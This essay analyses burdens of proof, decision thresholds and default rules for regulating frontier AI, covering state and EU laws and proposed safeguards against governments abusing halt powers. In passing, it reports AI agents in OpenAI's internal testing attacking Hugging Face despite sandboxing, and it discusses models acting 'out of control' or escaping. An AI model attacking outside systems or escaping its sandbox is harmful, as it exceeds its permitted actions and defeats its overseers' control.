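Criminal courts apply a standard of this kind when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If F is 10 for convicting an innocent person and M is 1 for acquitting a guilty one, the formula gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. Vermeule (2007), in *A New Deal for Civil Liberties*, describes the reasonable-doubt rule as a dubious precautionary principle against wrongful conviction. He notes that other writers have chosen ratios from one to a hundred or more, which would put the threshold anywhere from 50% to 99% or higher, and that few of them support their choice with facts.

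He also objects that the rule ignores the crimes that guilty people commit after going free. Because of those crimes, a rule meant to protect the innocent could increase the total harm to them. *Optimizing Constitutionalism* repeats the point and adds a joke from the literature on risk that, if violence is a public health problem, the precautionary principle would seem to favour locking up people forecast to be dangerous, however uncertain the forecast.

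Vermeule is right that M should include later crimes. But he compares only one defendant's loss with the losses of that defendant's possible victims. The rule also makes it harder for a government to remove its opponents by convicting them on weak evidence. That risk belongs in F, and it would justify a high ratio even for a legislator who cared equally about a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal.

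Applying the 91% threshold to frontier AI would be a mistake. A legislature that refused to approve the agency until it was 91% sure of the danger would be acting as if F were 800. For F to be that high, despotism would have to be eight times as bad as dangerous AI with no inspectors, even if abuse were certain. The opposite demand, that companies prove beyond reasonable doubt that AI is safe, means granting the power as soon as the chance of danger exceeds 9%. That is correct if F is 8, or if ministers would abuse a needless power no more than eight times in a hundred. Some governments may be that trustworthy, but anyone who makes this demand is claiming that theirs is.

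Courts have lowered the standard when a wrongful release seemed more dangerous than usual. Yaser Hamdi was an American citizen whom the US military held as an enemy combatant after his capture in Afghanistan. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), a plurality of the Supreme Court rejected the government's claim that it could hold him without a real hearing. But it allowed a presumption in favour of the government's evidence, which Hamdi would have to rebut. Vermeule thinks the relaxation was sensible because freeing an enemy fighter by mistake could get people killed, which raises M in the formula and so lowers the threshold.

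The example is imperfect. Hamdi was not on trial, so the reasonable-doubt rule did not strictly apply to him, and the plurality was choosing a standard for a new kind of hearing. The evidence for a higher M was also thin. Vermeule wrote in the 2007 essay that "many" detainees released from Guantanamo had returned to fight, and in the later book that "not a few" had, citing the same newspaper article both times. F had also risen, as he admits, because an innocent detainee faced confinement with no end date, which might be worse than a fixed sentence of the same expected length. If both costs rise, the threshold can move either way.

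More capable AI would make a mistake more serious, but it would also make a despotism more durable and harder to resist. People often cite the first effect to argue that the state should need less proof as AI becomes more capable. The threshold of proof falls only if that effect is larger than the second.

A high standard may also fail under pressure. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), American governments have been able to ban speech to keep order only if the speaker intends to cause an imminent breach of the law and is likely to succeed. Vermeule notes that in 1979 a judge nevertheless stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although no one had plausibly shown that the writer intended harm. He argues that judges set the test aside when they feared a grave enough danger. A legislature that required near-certainty before any halt order should expect judges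 to relax that standard too when a model frightens them. It might get better protection from a moderate standard that judges would still apply in a crisis.

### Grounds for placing the burden

Four of the factors lawyers use to assign the burden of proof apply here: who creates the risk, who has the information, who gains, and who can correct a mistake.

It seems fair that whoever creates a danger should have to answer for it. On that principle, developers should show that training frontier models is safe, and the state should show that the agency it sets up won't entrench despotism. Vermeule, drawing on the philosopher John Dewey and on Sunstein, would reject the distinction between dangers the state creates and dangers it allows. On their view, the state's laws already determine who may control whom, and a private killing that a different policy would have prevented is partly the state's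 doing. If so, a legislature that doesn't regulate AI companies has helped to create the danger from AI. The state is then answerable for both risks, but developers are still answerable for theirs, because they could have decided not to train the model.

Developers know the most about a model while they are training it and the agency has not yet seen it, which is a reason to put the burden of proof on them. They can run the tests, and an outsider may not even know that the training run exists. But it is much easier for a company to show that a model has a dangerous ability than to show that it has none. Putting the burden on the company is therefore harsher than it looks, at least if the standard of proof is high.

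After an inspection, the state may have evidence the company has not seen, such as secret test results or intelligence about foreign hackers. A company that has to disprove secret evidence is in much the same position as a detainee at Guantanamo. In *Bismullah v. Gates* (2007), a federal appeals court tried to correct this problem for detainees by requiring the record for an appeal to include all the evidence "reasonably available" in government files. The directors of the major intelligence agencies said the search would be prohibitively expensive. The full court split five to five on whether to rehear the case, and the Supreme Court later vacated the decision. In reply to the appeals court, Vermeule argued that such a right always leaves someone worse off, perhaps other detainees whose cases get less attention. That concern is fair when there are hundreds of prisoners, but it is a much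 weaker objection to giving a handful of AI companies the right to see the grounds for a halt order. Anthropic says it was not given such grounds in June.

Nobody knows how a future minister will behave, so if the state bears the burden of proof on that question, it can't meet that burden by disclosing its files. Its only evidence is the design of the agency and the record of its courts.

Companies and ministers both gain from being believed, so this ground puts a burden of proof on each. It also applies to people who appear to argue against their own interests. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the frontier AI bill that Illinois passed this year, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them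 from competitors, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports. The Illinois law is weak evidence for his suspicion, because its heaviest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, which excludes most potential rivals.

Finally, the side whose mistake would be harder to undo should have to prove more. For a single training run, this usually favours the agency, because a halt is easier to undo than the theft or release of a model. For the statute, it may favour the companies, because repeal may prove impossible. The difference between the two cases is much smaller where courts work quickly and ministers obey them.

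Most of the grounds for assigning the burden of proof place it on the developer when the question is whether a particular training run should continue, but on the state when the question is whether it should have the power to stop runs at all. People who cite only the grounds that suit them often use arguments about one question to answer the other.

### When neither side meets its burden

The natural compromise is to give both sides a burden of proof. Developers would have to show that frontier AI is safe enough to leave without the power, and the state would have to show that the power is safe enough to grant. If only one side succeeds, the result is clear. If both succeed, the agency would do little harm and little good. Legislatures face the difficult case, in which neither side can meet its burden.

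Suppose experts agree only that the chance of dangerous AI is between 5% and 30%, and that the chance of abuse is between 5% and 40% whether or not AI is dangerous. Under the rule that the threshold is 1.25 times the chance of abuse, the threshold could be anywhere from about 6% to 50%. The developers would have to show that the chance of dangerous AI is below 6%, the lowest possible threshold, but it could be as high as 30%. The state would have to show that it is above 50%, and no expert puts it that high. Neither side can meet its burden, but the legislature must still vote, and it is left with the same contradictory guidance as under a strong precautionary principle applied to both risks.

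Courts avoid this because they never put the burden of persuasion on both parties for the same question. When the evidence is evenly balanced, one party loses, usually the one who asked the court to act. A legislature would need a similar rule. Any such rule favors one side by default, so it has to be defended on other grounds.

Evidence law offers a way to make ties rarer by separating the burden of production, the duty to bring evidence forward, from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is balanced. A company could bear the first and the agency the second. The company would have to hand over its test results and describe its precautions, and a judge would presume danger if it refused. If it complied, the agency would have to persuade the judge of the danger. This uses the developers' better information without requiring them to prove that nothing could go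 wrong. It works well for single halt orders but helps less with the vote on the statute, because nobody can produce comparable evidence about how a future government would behave.

### What current laws and proposals require

Most of the rules that governments have adopted for frontier AI put a burden of production on companies and go no further.

In July Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. From January 2028 it must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether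 the developer has followed its own framework and met the Act's other duties, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

The wording limits the burden further. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed before final passage, bars materially false statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith. The auditor sees everything it reasonably needs, but the company may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from the version the state receives. Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in other civil suits, the attorney general would normally have to show that a violation was more likely than not. The agency in the example would have more at its disposal than Illinois would, and so could also misuse more.

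TechNet, a trade group, objected that auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. But Latham & Watkins expects few qualified candidates at first, because accountants may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. TechNet's complaint would be more serious if auditors had to certify that a model was safe, rather than check whether a company kept its own written promises, which is easier but gives the public less information.

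New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but has no audit. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, companies' duties include registering, publishing a framework, reporting incidents and regularly summarising the risks from internal use of their models. The state's registration portal is open, and on 17 November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems independently and help the state review the companies' frameworks. An independent evaluator would reduce the developers' advantage in information.

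Governor Kathy Hochul is also considering kill switches for advanced models that act out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). That would bring New York closer to a halt order. The effect would depend largely on whether the company or the state held the switch, and on who had to prove that the model was out of control.

The main federal instrument is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that six companies signed on 29 September, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It provides for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to review the results. Administration officials met the signatories again on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports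 that the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. If an auditor finds a problem, the company's board decides what to do.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Unless the company rebuts this presumption, it must evaluate the model and reduce the risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can also evaluate a model itself, ask for safeguards if the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The company bears the burden of persuasion only on whether the duties apply to it, and the Commission still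 has to justify intervening.

Two other proposals would make companies prove safety. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a ban on developing AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The other proposal is the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988, and OpenAI took up the idea in September 2026. A company that writes a safety case for its own managers bears no legal burden, but if a regulator must accept the case before training starts, the company can't train the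 system until it convinces the regulator.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, takes the opposite position in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to experiment with new technology by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict it must make a compelling case that it will cause serious harm. He thinks society can deal with most problems as they arise, and that policy built around worst-case scenarios will prevent the best outcomes. He allows for precaution against harm that is immediate, irreversible and catastrophic.

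| Rule or proposal | Who bears the burden | What they must show | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Anyone who wants to build superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety, plus public support | The ban stays |
| Safety case, as a legal condition | The developer | That the system is safe enough for its use | No permission |
| EU AI Act | The company on whether its model is covered; the Commission on intervening | No systemic risk; serious and substantiated concern | The duties apply, but the model stays on sale |
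| Illinois SB 315 | The company for disclosure and audits; the attorney general for violations | That the company follows its own framework; that it broke the law | Training continues |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, without an audit | As in Illinois | Training continues |
| White House accord | No one in law | Companies report to their own auditors and boards | Training continues |
| Permissionless innovation | Whoever wants a restriction | A compelling case of serious harm | Training continues |

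In most of these rows, the company can carry on if a dispute about danger is inconclusive. That is roughly Thierer's default, although the lawmakers in Illinois and New York would probably not describe their work that way.

Each of the two extremes implies a value for F. If a "compelling case" means a probability of 75%, then with M at 80, F would have to be 240, more than twice the loss from certain despotism in the example. Thierer could reply that F should include all the inventions a restriction would prevent, which the example leaves out. That is fair, but the benefits of AI would have to be enormous, and the halt would have to prevent most of them. If "broad scientific consensus" means that at most a 1% chance of danger remains, a ban would be right only if F were about 0.8, meaning its enforcers would build a needless despotism less than one time in a hundred. The signatories could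 answer that superintelligence is far more dangerous than the AI in the example, so M is much larger. But a ban on something that companies can attempt in any large data centre would also need inspectors, probably more intrusive ones.

None of the rules makes the state show that its own powers are safe from abuse, and some also leave the state's use of AI outside their scope. The EU's AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to Latham & Watkins, the laws of Illinois, New York and California all exclude the lawful activity of the federal government from their definition of catastrophic risk. A surveillance model that a government lawfully ordered would therefore not count as a catastrophic risk on that account, whatever the government later did with it. The exclusion is still a sensible way to avoid a constitutional fight,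 since a US state could hardly regulate the federal government.

This matters more as proposals for stronger powers appear. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. That power would be narrower than the stop-and-inspect power and would probably have missed the unreleased model behind the attack on Hugging Face. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, originally barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, now wants it to override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group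 CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though she has not released the full text.

That change creates its own burden. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one. The comparison is fairly easy for a law that only requires reports. For a state law that let a governor halt training runs, it would depend on whether one was counting protection from AI or protection from the governor.

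## Which defaults can be defended

If neither side can meet its burden of proof, the legislature needs a standing rule for what happens next. Four asymmetric defaults recur in arguments about AI: withholding powers from the state until someone proves they are needed, restricting AI until someone proves it safe, taking whichever step is easier to undo, and granting powers only with safeguards.

### Withholding powers until someone proves the need

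The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for withholding in March 2026, soon after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *I’m glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (2026), he says he would probably have refused Anthropic's models too if he had run the Pentagon, because an army cannot let a contractor switch off technology it relies on. He objects to the government going further and trying to damage the company's other business.

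He fears that a law written to control AI would make such pressure much easier. Terms like "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are so vague that putting them into law would hand "a fully loaded bazooka" to a future leader who wants more power. Officials could call a model deceptive for telling users that the government's tariffs are a mistake, a threat to national security for refusing to help with surveillance, or an autonomy risk for refusing an order.

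Patel also thinks the technology itself favours whoever already has authority. He estimates that the United States has 100 million surveillance cameras. Having an AI model examine one frame from each every ten seconds would cost about $30 billion a year at present prices, and he expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold each year. On that trend, watching every camera would cost less by 2030 than remodelling the White House. After that, he argues, only a shared expectation that governments don't do this would prevent it.

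Dean Ball, who was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, reaches a similar default for a different reason. He told Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that "regulation invites path dependency", and that ambitious rules adopted too early could lock society into a bad arrangement. He holds this view even though he puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%. His example is open-source AI, which might protect people against a company worth $50 trillion or might turn out to be terrible, so a government that restricted it now would be guessing.

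New evidence affects these arguments differently. Ball's weakens as people learn more about AI, and he has changed his position accordingly. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, a year later, after new "reasoning" models impressed him. Patel's argument gets stronger as AI improves, because a despot would gain more by controlling it. A frightening test result might therefore persuade Ball to accept the stop-and-inspect power but make Patel more determined to refuse it.

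The main objection is that a government without the new power still has the old ones. Patel points out that the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with a 2018 law meant to keep Huawei's parts out of military equipment and with the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in the 1950s to keep steel mills and ammunition factories running. Harmonious Discourse's *The Captured Exception*, a commentary on June's events, notes that the US government disclaimed any licensing of AI in an executive order and, within the same fortnight, sent a letter that forbade deployment without its permission. The commentary concludes that the state kept its freedom to decide each case by declining to bind itself with a general rule. If so, a narrow statute could leave a government with less power than no statute, provided that it also barred such improvised measures.

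Patel admits that some regulation is probably inevitable and that coordination could reduce some of the risk, but he doesn't know how to design a regulator that would not tempt a government to take control. He would ban specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws that limit how the state itself uses it. He argues that societies handled the Industrial Revolution this way, by restricting particular weapons and leaving factories in private hands.

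That answer covers misuse better than loss of control. Kristian Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, says the hard question is where a risk attaches and whether a proposed fix aims at that point. If a criminal uses a finished model to attack a bank, the risk attaches to the use. In the July attack on Hugging Face, it attached to OpenAI's internal testing, and nobody had decided to use the agents for an attack. Rules about use can also reach further than their supporters expect. *Ninety-Five Theses on AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where Ball now works, cites the EU's AI Act as a case where regulating by use or risk produced a broader law than regulating the technology would have.

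A strict version of this default has a simpler flaw, because a state barred from inspecting private data centres may never find the proof. Ball avoids this by accepting transparency rules and whistleblower protections now. Patel says that a company should not remain in private hands if it gains an insurmountable lead and could build robot armies alone. He would have to accept similar measures, because someone would need to notice that this had happened.

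### Restricting AI until someone proves it safe

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) offers the best reason for reversing the default. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made an atomic bomb from a few household materials. Physicists did not know beforehand that this was impossible.

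Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation very likely, unless people can police dangerous acts before they happen and govern some matters globally. If frontier AI might be a technology that causes such devastation, a legislature that waits for proof of danger may not get it until the disaster happens. This risk supports the ban that the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for. Bostrom draws a weaker conclusion. He treats the hypothesis as one reason among others, and doubts that the world could give up technological development.

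He also says that to stop individuals from using an easy weapon of mass destruction, a state might need to watch everyone all the time. He imagines people wearing cameras and microphones while AI interprets the recordings. He warns that such a system could help a despotic regime entrench itself, and that building "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it. The system would also need the kind of AI that a strict default might forbid.

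Defenders of a ban can answer that frontier AI doesn't call for anything so extreme. Today's largest training runs need big, power-hungry sites, so inspectors could watch a few hundred buildings and leave everyone else alone. This is a good reply while it remains true, but if better methods let a small firm train a dangerous model on ordinary equipment, enforcing the ban would require something closer to Bostrom's devices. The default therefore restricts liberty least now, and its supporters have to explain what they would do when enforcement becomes more intrusive. thedavidsj makes a related complaint about people who present the choice as one between a high risk of extinction and a "cosmically irrelevant delay" in enjoying AI's benefits. He replies that whether the delay is so harmless depends on how a government brings it about.

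A ban also has a downside even if nobody abuses it. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, an essay on LessWrong, warns that too much caution could delay advanced AI for a long time, leaving people exposed to other catastrophes it might have prevented. One reader replied that nearly all those dangers have remedies that are not existential risks themselves, such as colonies away from Earth, so only the help AI adds beyond those remedies should count. That is the right way to count the benefit, but colonies are decades away at best and a pandemic may not be, so the added help could still be large.

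Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends a milder version of this default. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he rejects the idea that AI will go wrong by default but thinks a credible risk is enough reason for his company to accept significant costs. He says regulation is different because "we are forcing a wide range of actors to bear economic costs", in a passage that Lockwood quotes. Ball likewise thinks people may bet on their own forecasts but need much more certainty before imposing them on millions. Amodei has since published a policy essay alongside a legislative proposal on testing frontier models. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. He committed Anthropic to having the outside evaluators.

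These defaults require time and witnesses, which need a weaker justification than a ban, and they don't require a company to prove that its model is safe. The obvious suspicion is that a leading company gains from an agreed slowdown because it keeps its lead. Patel worries instead that Anthropic has been naive about what a government would do with the regulator Anthropic wants. The Pentagon's conduct gives that worry some support. In his statement on the dispute, Amodei says officials threatened both to label Anthropic a security risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act on the ground that its model was essential to national security. He calls these threats contradictory.

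### Taking the step that is easier to undo

A rule that favours reversible steps looks attractive because the legislature only has to ask which mistake it could correct, without deciding which catastrophe is worse. Sunstein's principle about irreversible harm and Ball's worry about path dependency both lend it support.

This rule has the same problem as the burden of proof, in that it tends to favour the agency when the question is a single halt order but to favour waiting when the question is the statute. Winter and Bullock argue that regulatory regimes are stickier than people expect, and they add a rough presumption that new technologies have usually brought a net benefit in the long run. Someone who shared their concern for keeping options open but not that presumption might prefer an early pause.

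Small steps that are each reversible can also add up to an irreversible change. Repeated short halts, for example, can ruin a company. Similarly, any one training run can be stopped, but a country whose hospitals and army depend on the resulting models may not be able to stop using them.

Legislators are often wrong about what they can undo. When Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, it kept the power to end a presidential emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature. In 1983, the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that legislative vetoes like this one were unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can block, as Donald Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end his emergency at the Mexican border. A legislature estimating *r* in 1976, as in the repeal-or-enact example, would have been far too optimistic.

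Defenders of the rule can reply that a statute can be written to be easier to undo. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* suggests a severe version: once an official had even considered using the supply chain law against an American company, that was probably reason enough to repeal it, however useful it was against Huawei. As a general rule, this would eliminate every power a state has, because some official will always consider misusing it. It also relies on the government to give up the power it was misusing. A more practical version would suspend the agency's power to halt runs as soon as a court found that it had used an order to punish a company. The power would then stay suspended by default unless the minister won a vote in the legislature to restore it.

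### Granting powers only with safeguards

That is already a version of Story's rule on armies, to check a power rather than withhold it. In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht gives a reason to adopt it that doesn't depend on trusting the state. He calls his position "optimistic fatalism". He thinks governments will take control of frontier AI because nation states are powerful and the security risks are real. If the public trusts them blindly, he expects power to become concentrated and entrenched, with frontier AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. On this view, nobody can withhold the power, so opponents should focus on its terms.

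Five safeguards could apply to the stop-and-inspect power.

A sunset clause would end the whole statute after, say, three years unless the legislature voted to renew it. This shifts the burden of winning a vote from the statute's opponents to its supporters. Opponents of an ordinary American statute have to pass a repeal through both houses and usually need the president's agreement, or two-thirds of each house to override him. With a sunset clause, supporters would have to pass a renewal through both houses to keep the statute, even if the president backed it.

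Purpose limits would address part of Patel's complaint about vague wording. The statute would list the dangerous abilities that justify a halt, as the if-then rules do, and drop any general reference to national security. It would also restrict where information goes, so inspectors could not tell the Pentagon's buyers which companies were training which models, and a breach would be a crime.

A court-order rule would require a judge's permission for any halt longer than a few days, and the company would see the grounds for the halt. If some evidence had to stay secret, a lawyer with security clearance could contest it on the company's behalf.

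Splitting authority would mean that inspectors could not issue halt orders, and the people who issue them could not choose which sites to inspect. The early-warning system proposed in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) shows how easily a designer can get this wrong. Companies would report dangerous findings about their internal models to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to working groups independent of the reporting company. As an illustration, Mehta gives the legal intake to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. The government used those controls to take Anthropic's models off the market in June. An office with that power should not also receive every company's confidential reports.

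The remaining safeguard is verification that reveals little confidential information. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training while the company keeps a record of the run. Inspectors would later check a sample of snapshots against the record to confirm that the run was the size the company declared. They would not need a copy of the model or the names of the company's customers. Mehta aims for something similar on paper, with a standard report that officials can act on without seeing trade secrets. Checking a declared run is easier than searching all computing for forbidden uses, which thedavidsj found impossible. But it doesn't show whether the model is dangerous, which still requires testing.

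#### Whether the safeguards would hold

Section 215 of the Patriot Act is a hard test for these safeguards because it had three of them. Congress passed it in 2001 with an expiry date, limited it to authorised investigations, and required orders from a special court. The National Security Agency still used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Patel cites the programme as evidence of how governments stretch the meaning of words, since officials argued that all the records were relevant because some might be. The court heard only the government's side. Congress renewed the section more than once while most of the public did not know about the bulk collection.

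After Snowden's leak in 2013, the safeguards began to work. The section was due to expire in June 2015, so Congress had to vote, and it ended the bulk collection. In 2020 the section lapsed because the two houses could not agree on a renewal. A sunset clause seems to be of little use unless legislators know how officials have used the power. The AI case is better in one respect, because a company always knows when the agency has halted its run and has a strong reason to complain. But customers might never find out that an inspector has read their data.

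A statute can also fail to close the older routes. In 1978 Congress made its surveillance laws the exclusive means of wiretapping for national security. After the attacks of 2001 the Bush administration wiretapped without the court orders those laws required, and the public learned of it only in 2005. A similar clause in the AI statute might deter an ordinary minister, but not one who already ignores courts. This is Hamilton's futility objection, and it counts more against purpose limits and warrants, which work only if someone enforces them, than against limits on what inspectors collect. No later minister can use information that inspectors never collected. If a legislature expects its courts to weaken, it should rely more on limiting collection than on rules for handling the information collected.

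The other objection is that safeguards make a power easier to grant. Legislators who would have rejected the bare power vote for the safeguarded one, and then the safeguards decay. On the earlier invented figures, if despotism and AI catastrophe are equally bad, the bare power is already better than none, so even a safeguard that always fails does no harm. If despotism is instead three times as bad, the totals are 11 for no power, 12 for the bare power and 10.1 for the safeguarded one. If a bare bill has a 30% chance of passing, the expected total is 11.3. If safeguards raise that chance to 60% and never fail, the expected total is about 10.5. The safeguards do more harm than good only if they fail more than about 74% of the time, leaving the bare power.

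So the objection applies mainly to people who think the power without safeguards is worse than no power, and who expect most safeguards to collapse. In some countries, safeguards have collapsed that often. On these figures, narrow verification is the better choice for those countries, because it leaves ministers no halt order to abuse when the safeguards fail.

### Whether a default only protects what already exists

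Many people think it is worse to cause a disaster than to fail to prevent one, and defaults seem to reflect this view. Using a default means judging each option by how much it might improve or worsen things compared with some baseline, and giving extra weight to any worsening. The result then depends mostly on the choice of baseline.

Suppose, to simplify the running example, that inspectors would prevent all the damage from dangerous AI. There is a 50% chance that AI is dangerous, in which case having no agency causes a loss of 100, and a 50% chance that it is benign and ministers would abuse an agency, in which case having one causes a loss of D. A neutral legislator would create the agency if D were below 100. A legislator who gives double weight to any worsening of the status quo would create one only if 100 were more than 2D, so D would have to be below 50. If an agency already existed,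 she would abolish it only if D were more than 200. For any D between 50 and 200, she keeps whatever her country already has. Two countries with the same evidence and the same values could therefore keep opposite laws indefinitely, with each law defended as the cautious choice.

The same attitude makes almost any change look bad, since any new policy might backfire in unforeseen ways. One repair, roughly what minimax regret does, is to compare every option with every other and treat none as the baseline. This removes the bias, but it also leaves no default. At a D of 100, the two options then tie, as they should, because they offer the same chances of the same losses.

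In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Toby Ord suggest a way to detect status quo bias. When someone opposes a change in one direction, the test is to ask whether they would favour a change in the other. If they oppose both, they need a reason to think the present position is about right.

Patel's argument passes the test, because the temptation he describes would be a reason to abolish an AI regulator as well as a reason not to create one. Ball's argument from ignorance doesn't pass on its own, since a legislature that doesn't know enough to create the agency presumably doesn't know enough to abolish it either. He needs the further claim that an agency is harder to remove than to build later. That is plausible for most statutes, but it is a claim about *r* and *g* and can turn out false. Those who would restrict AI until it is safe take as their baseline a world without the technology,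 rather than the status quo, in which companies are already training frontier models. They have to say why that baseline should count as neutral. The rule about safeguards passes easily, because it supports adding checks to an existing agency as much as to a new one.

Some reasons for leaving things as they are pass the test. Change takes money and time. An agency's ten-year record without abuse is evidence that a new agency lacks, though it is weak evidence about how a future minister would behave. The presumption against letting officials extend their own powers rests on who gains from the decision, so it would hold whatever a country's existing arrangements were.

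People may not agree on what the status quo is. In June the US government had a published policy of not licensing AI, but in practice it was deciding which models could stay on sale. Someone who wanted to preserve existing arrangements could have defended either the policy or the practice.

### Powers to learn, delay, forbid and command

Supporters of AI regulation can oppose some forms of government control without being inconsistent, because "control" covers several powers that carry different dangers. For example, a person can want the state to know what companies are training without wanting it to tell them what to train. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, was certainly too quick to accuse these supporters of inconsistency during the Pentagon dispute, when he wrote that everyone who had wanted government control of AI was now against it. 80,000 Hours' *Are Anthropic and its supporters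 hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026) quotes the charge and calls it completely wrong.

| Power | Example | Main way it could help a despot | Default that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| To learn | Inspect a data centre, require test results | Ministers find out which companies to pressure | Grant, but collect little and share it with the minister's overseers |
| To delay | Halt a run for two weeks | Repeated halts ruin a disobedient company | Grant with safeguards, and let each order lapse |
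| To forbid | Ban a run or a release indefinitely | Only obedient companies survive | Withhold unless the state proves the danger, with an exception for steps nobody can reverse |
| To command | Make a company build, alter or supply a model | The state acquires an obedient AI directly | Withhold |

Powers to gather information have the widest support. *Ninety-Five Theses on AI* holds that one can be ambivalent about most AI regulation and still favour oversight of the leading companies, and it recommends a temporary computing threshold to identify them. These powers also help every other default work, because whoever has to prove something needs evidence. Under the threshold formula, a measure that does little harm if unnecessary needs little proof. But information cannot be taken back once it is shared, so safeguards must be in place before these powers are granted.

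Delay needs more safeguards, and Mehta's system shows how a legislature could limit discretion over it. He estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do by multiplying three quantities: the computing used to train it, how freely it can act, and how many systems it can reach. A high score, or poor results in safety tests, would automatically bring more testing, tighter network isolation and limits on the speed of deployment. The requirements would relax when progress slowed. Because he multiplies, a powerful model in a perfect sandbox would score close to zero, so he sets a minimum for reach. The July attack supports this minimum, since OpenAI had put those agents in separate sandboxes too. The score is still an estimate, and whoever sets the weights can use them to raise a rival's score.

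The default is hardest to choose for a power to forbid. An indefinite ban on a training run can destroy a company and frighten others into obedience, which is a reason to make the state prove its case to a demanding standard. But nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, so reversibility favours a ban on release, at least for models with dangerous abilities. Ball's concern is a reason against such a ban, because a long series of refused releases would leave advanced AI with a few very rich companies. Giving each refusal a fixed term, with a new hearing at the end, would address some of his concern.

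Of the powers a government could have over AI companies, the power to order them to act improves safety least and would be the most useful to a despot. According to The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow*, the government considered using the Defense Production Act to try to force Anthropic to train a version of its model that would obey military orders. Such an order would not have reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe, and it might have removed a safeguard. Because this power hardly lowers the risk of catastrophe, even a small increase in the risk of despotism is enough reason to reject it. There is a case for narrow exceptions, such as ordering a company to repair a security flaw or shut down a system that has escaped control. Another is the monopoly Patel describes, though he would want much stronger evidence of it than a minister's word.

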